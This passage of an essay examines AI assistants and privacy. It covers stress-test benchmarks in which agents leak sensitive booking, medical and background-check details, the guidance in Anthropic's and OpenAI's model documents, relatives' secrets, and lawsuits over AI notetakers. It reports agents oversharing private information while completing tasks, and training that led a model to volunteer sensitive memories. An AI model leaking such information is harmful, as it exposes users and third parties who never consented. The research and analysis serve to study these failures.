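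Current agents often fail to make such distinctions, at least under pressure. For *AgentCIScope* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues built 936 tasks in working copies of 11 applications, including Gmail, WhatsApp and Booking. In one task, a recruiter's agent had to update a manager about a job candidate, and it passed on a sensitive record from the candidate's background check. The researchers tested 12 agents, combining eight models with four kinds of agent software. On the first attempt, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Every agent completed at least 93 per cent of the tasks, so a high completion rate does not show that an agent will protect sensitive information.

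The percentages come from a stress test, so they don't show how often agents leak information in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked something, and they worded the instructions to make oversharing more likely, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing.

The agents gave away 76.5 per cent of the booking details they should have protected but only 17.1 per cent of the credit card details, and they were also comparatively careful with medical records. An agent might therefore withhold the word "miscarriage" but still mention that she spent two nights at a hotel beside a maternity hospital, and a colleague could guess what had happened.

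How often an agent leaks information depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5 per cent of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6 per cent in OpenClaw, another agent program. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model therefore has to run its own tests instead of relying on the model's results. Workplace agents did somewhat better in *CI-Work*, a benchmark by Fu, Qin and colleagues, revealing sensitive information at rates between 15.8 and 50.9 per cent, but the tasks were different.

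Agents will increasingly deal with other agents, which can make them less discreet. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents disclosed more after seeing others disclose. If the hotel's booking agent first talked about other guests' circumstances, the woman's agent might reveal more about hers.

An agent may also find things she never disclosed. To book the hotel, it might search her inbox for her travel dates and find a letter from the hospital. Many people would be uneasy about this. The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues were, on average, unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, even in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Giving an agent access to information permits less than confiding it, just as a householder who lets a plumber in expects him to walk past her desk but not to read the letters on it.

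We can't easily tell how much models have improved since ConfAIde by comparing GPT-4's 39 per cent with Claude Opus 5's 32.5 per cent, because the newer tasks are much longer and the researchers chose them for their difficulty. Training can change the results. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model revealed about 26 per cent of the inappropriate facts after 48 of the CIMemories tasks, and special training kept the figure below 5 per cent. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which a model given further training to be helpful could start volunteering sensitive memories where they did not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers should therefore retest a model's discretion after changing the model.

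### "Is this private?"

The woman who asks this wants to know what the company and other people can do with her words. The first rule is dangerous if comforting her counts as helping. An unqualified "yes" would be false on any service that lets staff read chats, but "no" on its own might make her think her manager could see them.

A good answer can briefly tell her that the company stores the chat, that staff or contractors may read some conversations, and that training depends on a setting, which she can find with the assistant's directions. It would also tell her what she can still do, such as deleting the chat, since people may not think to ask until they have said something painful. If she seems to have a particular person in mind, the assistant can ask who it is, because a partner who uses the same tablet is a different problem from a contractor abroad.

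The assistant may not know the facts, however. It may have no access to her settings, and its training data about a company's policies can be out of date. Anthropic's policy, for example, changed in 2025. When the assistant isn't sure, it should say so and direct her to the current policy. The company can improve on this by including an up-to-date summary in the instructions the model reads before each conversation.

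A notice about data would be a dreadful first reply to someone who has just described a miscarriage. But if she writes, "I can only say this because I know it stays between us," she is acting on a false belief, and the assistant should include one sentence of correction in a kind reply. This is worth the awkwardness, because otherwise the company benefits from a mistake that its own product could have corrected.

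### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. The version published in January 2026 states that Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", and that this includes white lies. That rules out falsely promising confidentiality. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

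The guidance on using personal information is more general. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) commits the company to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". It tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. This supports asking the user before the agent writes to the airline, and checking less often in an ordinary chat.

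However, the 2025 document also advises a model that can't tell whether a user has changed the subject to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering how much time has passed. This passage is about which instructions still apply, and the advice makes sense for instructions. If a model also applied it to personal facts, it would be more likely to mention the miscarriage when the woman asked about holidays.

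Anthropic's constitution includes privacy among the values Claude should weigh when deciding whether and how to help. It also says that businesses building on Claude cannot direct it to take part in illegal data collection against users. Neither provision would settle what to put in the hotel's special requests box.

One reason to leave such matters to the model's judgement is that nobody could write a rule for every combination of fact, recipient and task. But the tests show that this judgement is uneven, and users can't easily predict it. A few firm defaults would help. For example, a model could leave health information out of messages to other people unless the user asks for it or the task plainly requires it, and an agent could always check before sending such information to someone new. Developers would still have to test whether models followed these defaults. OpenAI acknowledged in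 the 2025 document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### Her sister's secrets

Suppose the woman adds that her sister has had two miscarriages and has told only the family. The woman can't waive her sister's privacy, just as she can't waive her partner's, but that doesn't make it wrong for her to mention the miscarriages. People who need advice have always talked about their relatives, and an assistant that refused to discuss anyone who hadn't consented would be useless for most personal problems.

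The assistant may therefore use the sister's history to help the woman, for instance by suggesting that she mention it to her doctor. The case for any further use is weaker than it would be if the woman had shared information about herself. Saving the fact to memory, adding it to a training set or repeating it in a message to a cousin would each need a justification other than the woman's agreement. If the sister uses the same assistant, it must not let her find out what the woman said. Similarly, the EU's GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which would normally cover the woman's message, but not the company that processes it.

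Asking when unsure is less useful here because the assistant can ask only the woman, not her sister. The woman's answer is some evidence of what her sister would want, but it isn't her sister's permission. When a message to someone else doesn't need the sister's history, the assistant should leave that history out without asking.

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open models notice other people's interests in shared information such as group photographs, contact lists and meeting notes. Six of the models recognised more than 90 per cent of the time that the information belonged to several people. They were worse at identifying those people, and five of the eight scored below 77 per cent when asked whether sharing the information would be appropriate.

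The last result is weak evidence of judgement. The correct answer was always that sharing would be inappropriate, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The models were also from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are now old. A better test would include cases where sharing is fine, such as giving a sister's telephone number to the ambulance crew treating her.

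Memory can also lead an assistant to misjudge a user's relatives. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models sometimes applied stored information about the user to other people. If the woman asks why her sister has been quiet lately, the assistant might assume that her sister also has panic attacks, and the woman might believe it.

### Notetakers and people who never agreed

AI notetakers, which record and summarise meetings, can rely on one person's consent to cover everyone present. Suppose the woman discusses her leave with human resources on a video call, and the other person has a notetaker running. Like her sister, she has no account with the company that makes the tool, has not accepted its terms and has no opt-out switch.

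Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, sued the notetaker company in August 2025 after joining a Zoom call that its software recorded. Otter is accused in the litigation of training its transcription tool on people's conversations, as Ruehr notes in *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*.

Otter's notetaker at least appears as a participant in the meeting, but a newer suit, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, concerns one that doesn't. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, explain that Granola allegedly takes the sound from its customer's microphone and speakers, and advertises that nobody else will know it is there. It offers ways to notify the others, but the customer has to switch them on. On some plans, Granola also allegedly trains on anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out, and people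 without accounts can't opt out.

Laws differ on whether one person's consent is enough to record a conversation. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The suit against Granola argues that the company cannot rely on the federal one-party exception because it broke Californian and other laws.

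One-party consent has some justification when a participant wants to keep a record of a conversation. Anyone in a meeting may take notes and repeat what they heard, and a person who records a threat or an insult may need the evidence. These reasons don't justify letting a software company train on what the other participants said.

Someone who stays on the line after hearing that a call "will be recorded" has arguably agreed to a recording, but not to another company's use of it for training. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman heard this announcement when she telephoned a Chipotle restaurant. She alleges that SoundHound's voice agent answered and took her name and card details, and that SoundHound kept the conversation to improve its models. Callers have heard such announcements for decades and probably assume the restaurant is checking on its staff.

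Google has had more success so far. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that it had switched on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, giving the system access to their private communications. In July 2026 the court dismissed the complaint because the users had not identified any concrete harm or any personal information that Gemini had accessed. It also held that the users could not seek an order against the features because they could turn them off. That reasoning would not apply to a friend who emails one of them from another service, because the friend has no setting to turn off. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

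Some people do object when they have the chance. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that corporate lawyers have begun ejecting notetakers before meetings start. A junior employee is in a weaker position. If her manager's notetaker asks whether anyone minds, she would have to object in front of everyone, so her silence is poor evidence that she agrees.

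A notetaker could ask each participant privately before the meeting and fall back on ordinary notes if anyone declined, without revealing who had declined. The company that makes it could also exclude from training anything said by people without accounts. Meetings would start more slowly and the company would have less to train on, but it would no longer be treating its customer's agreement as if it came from everyone in the room.
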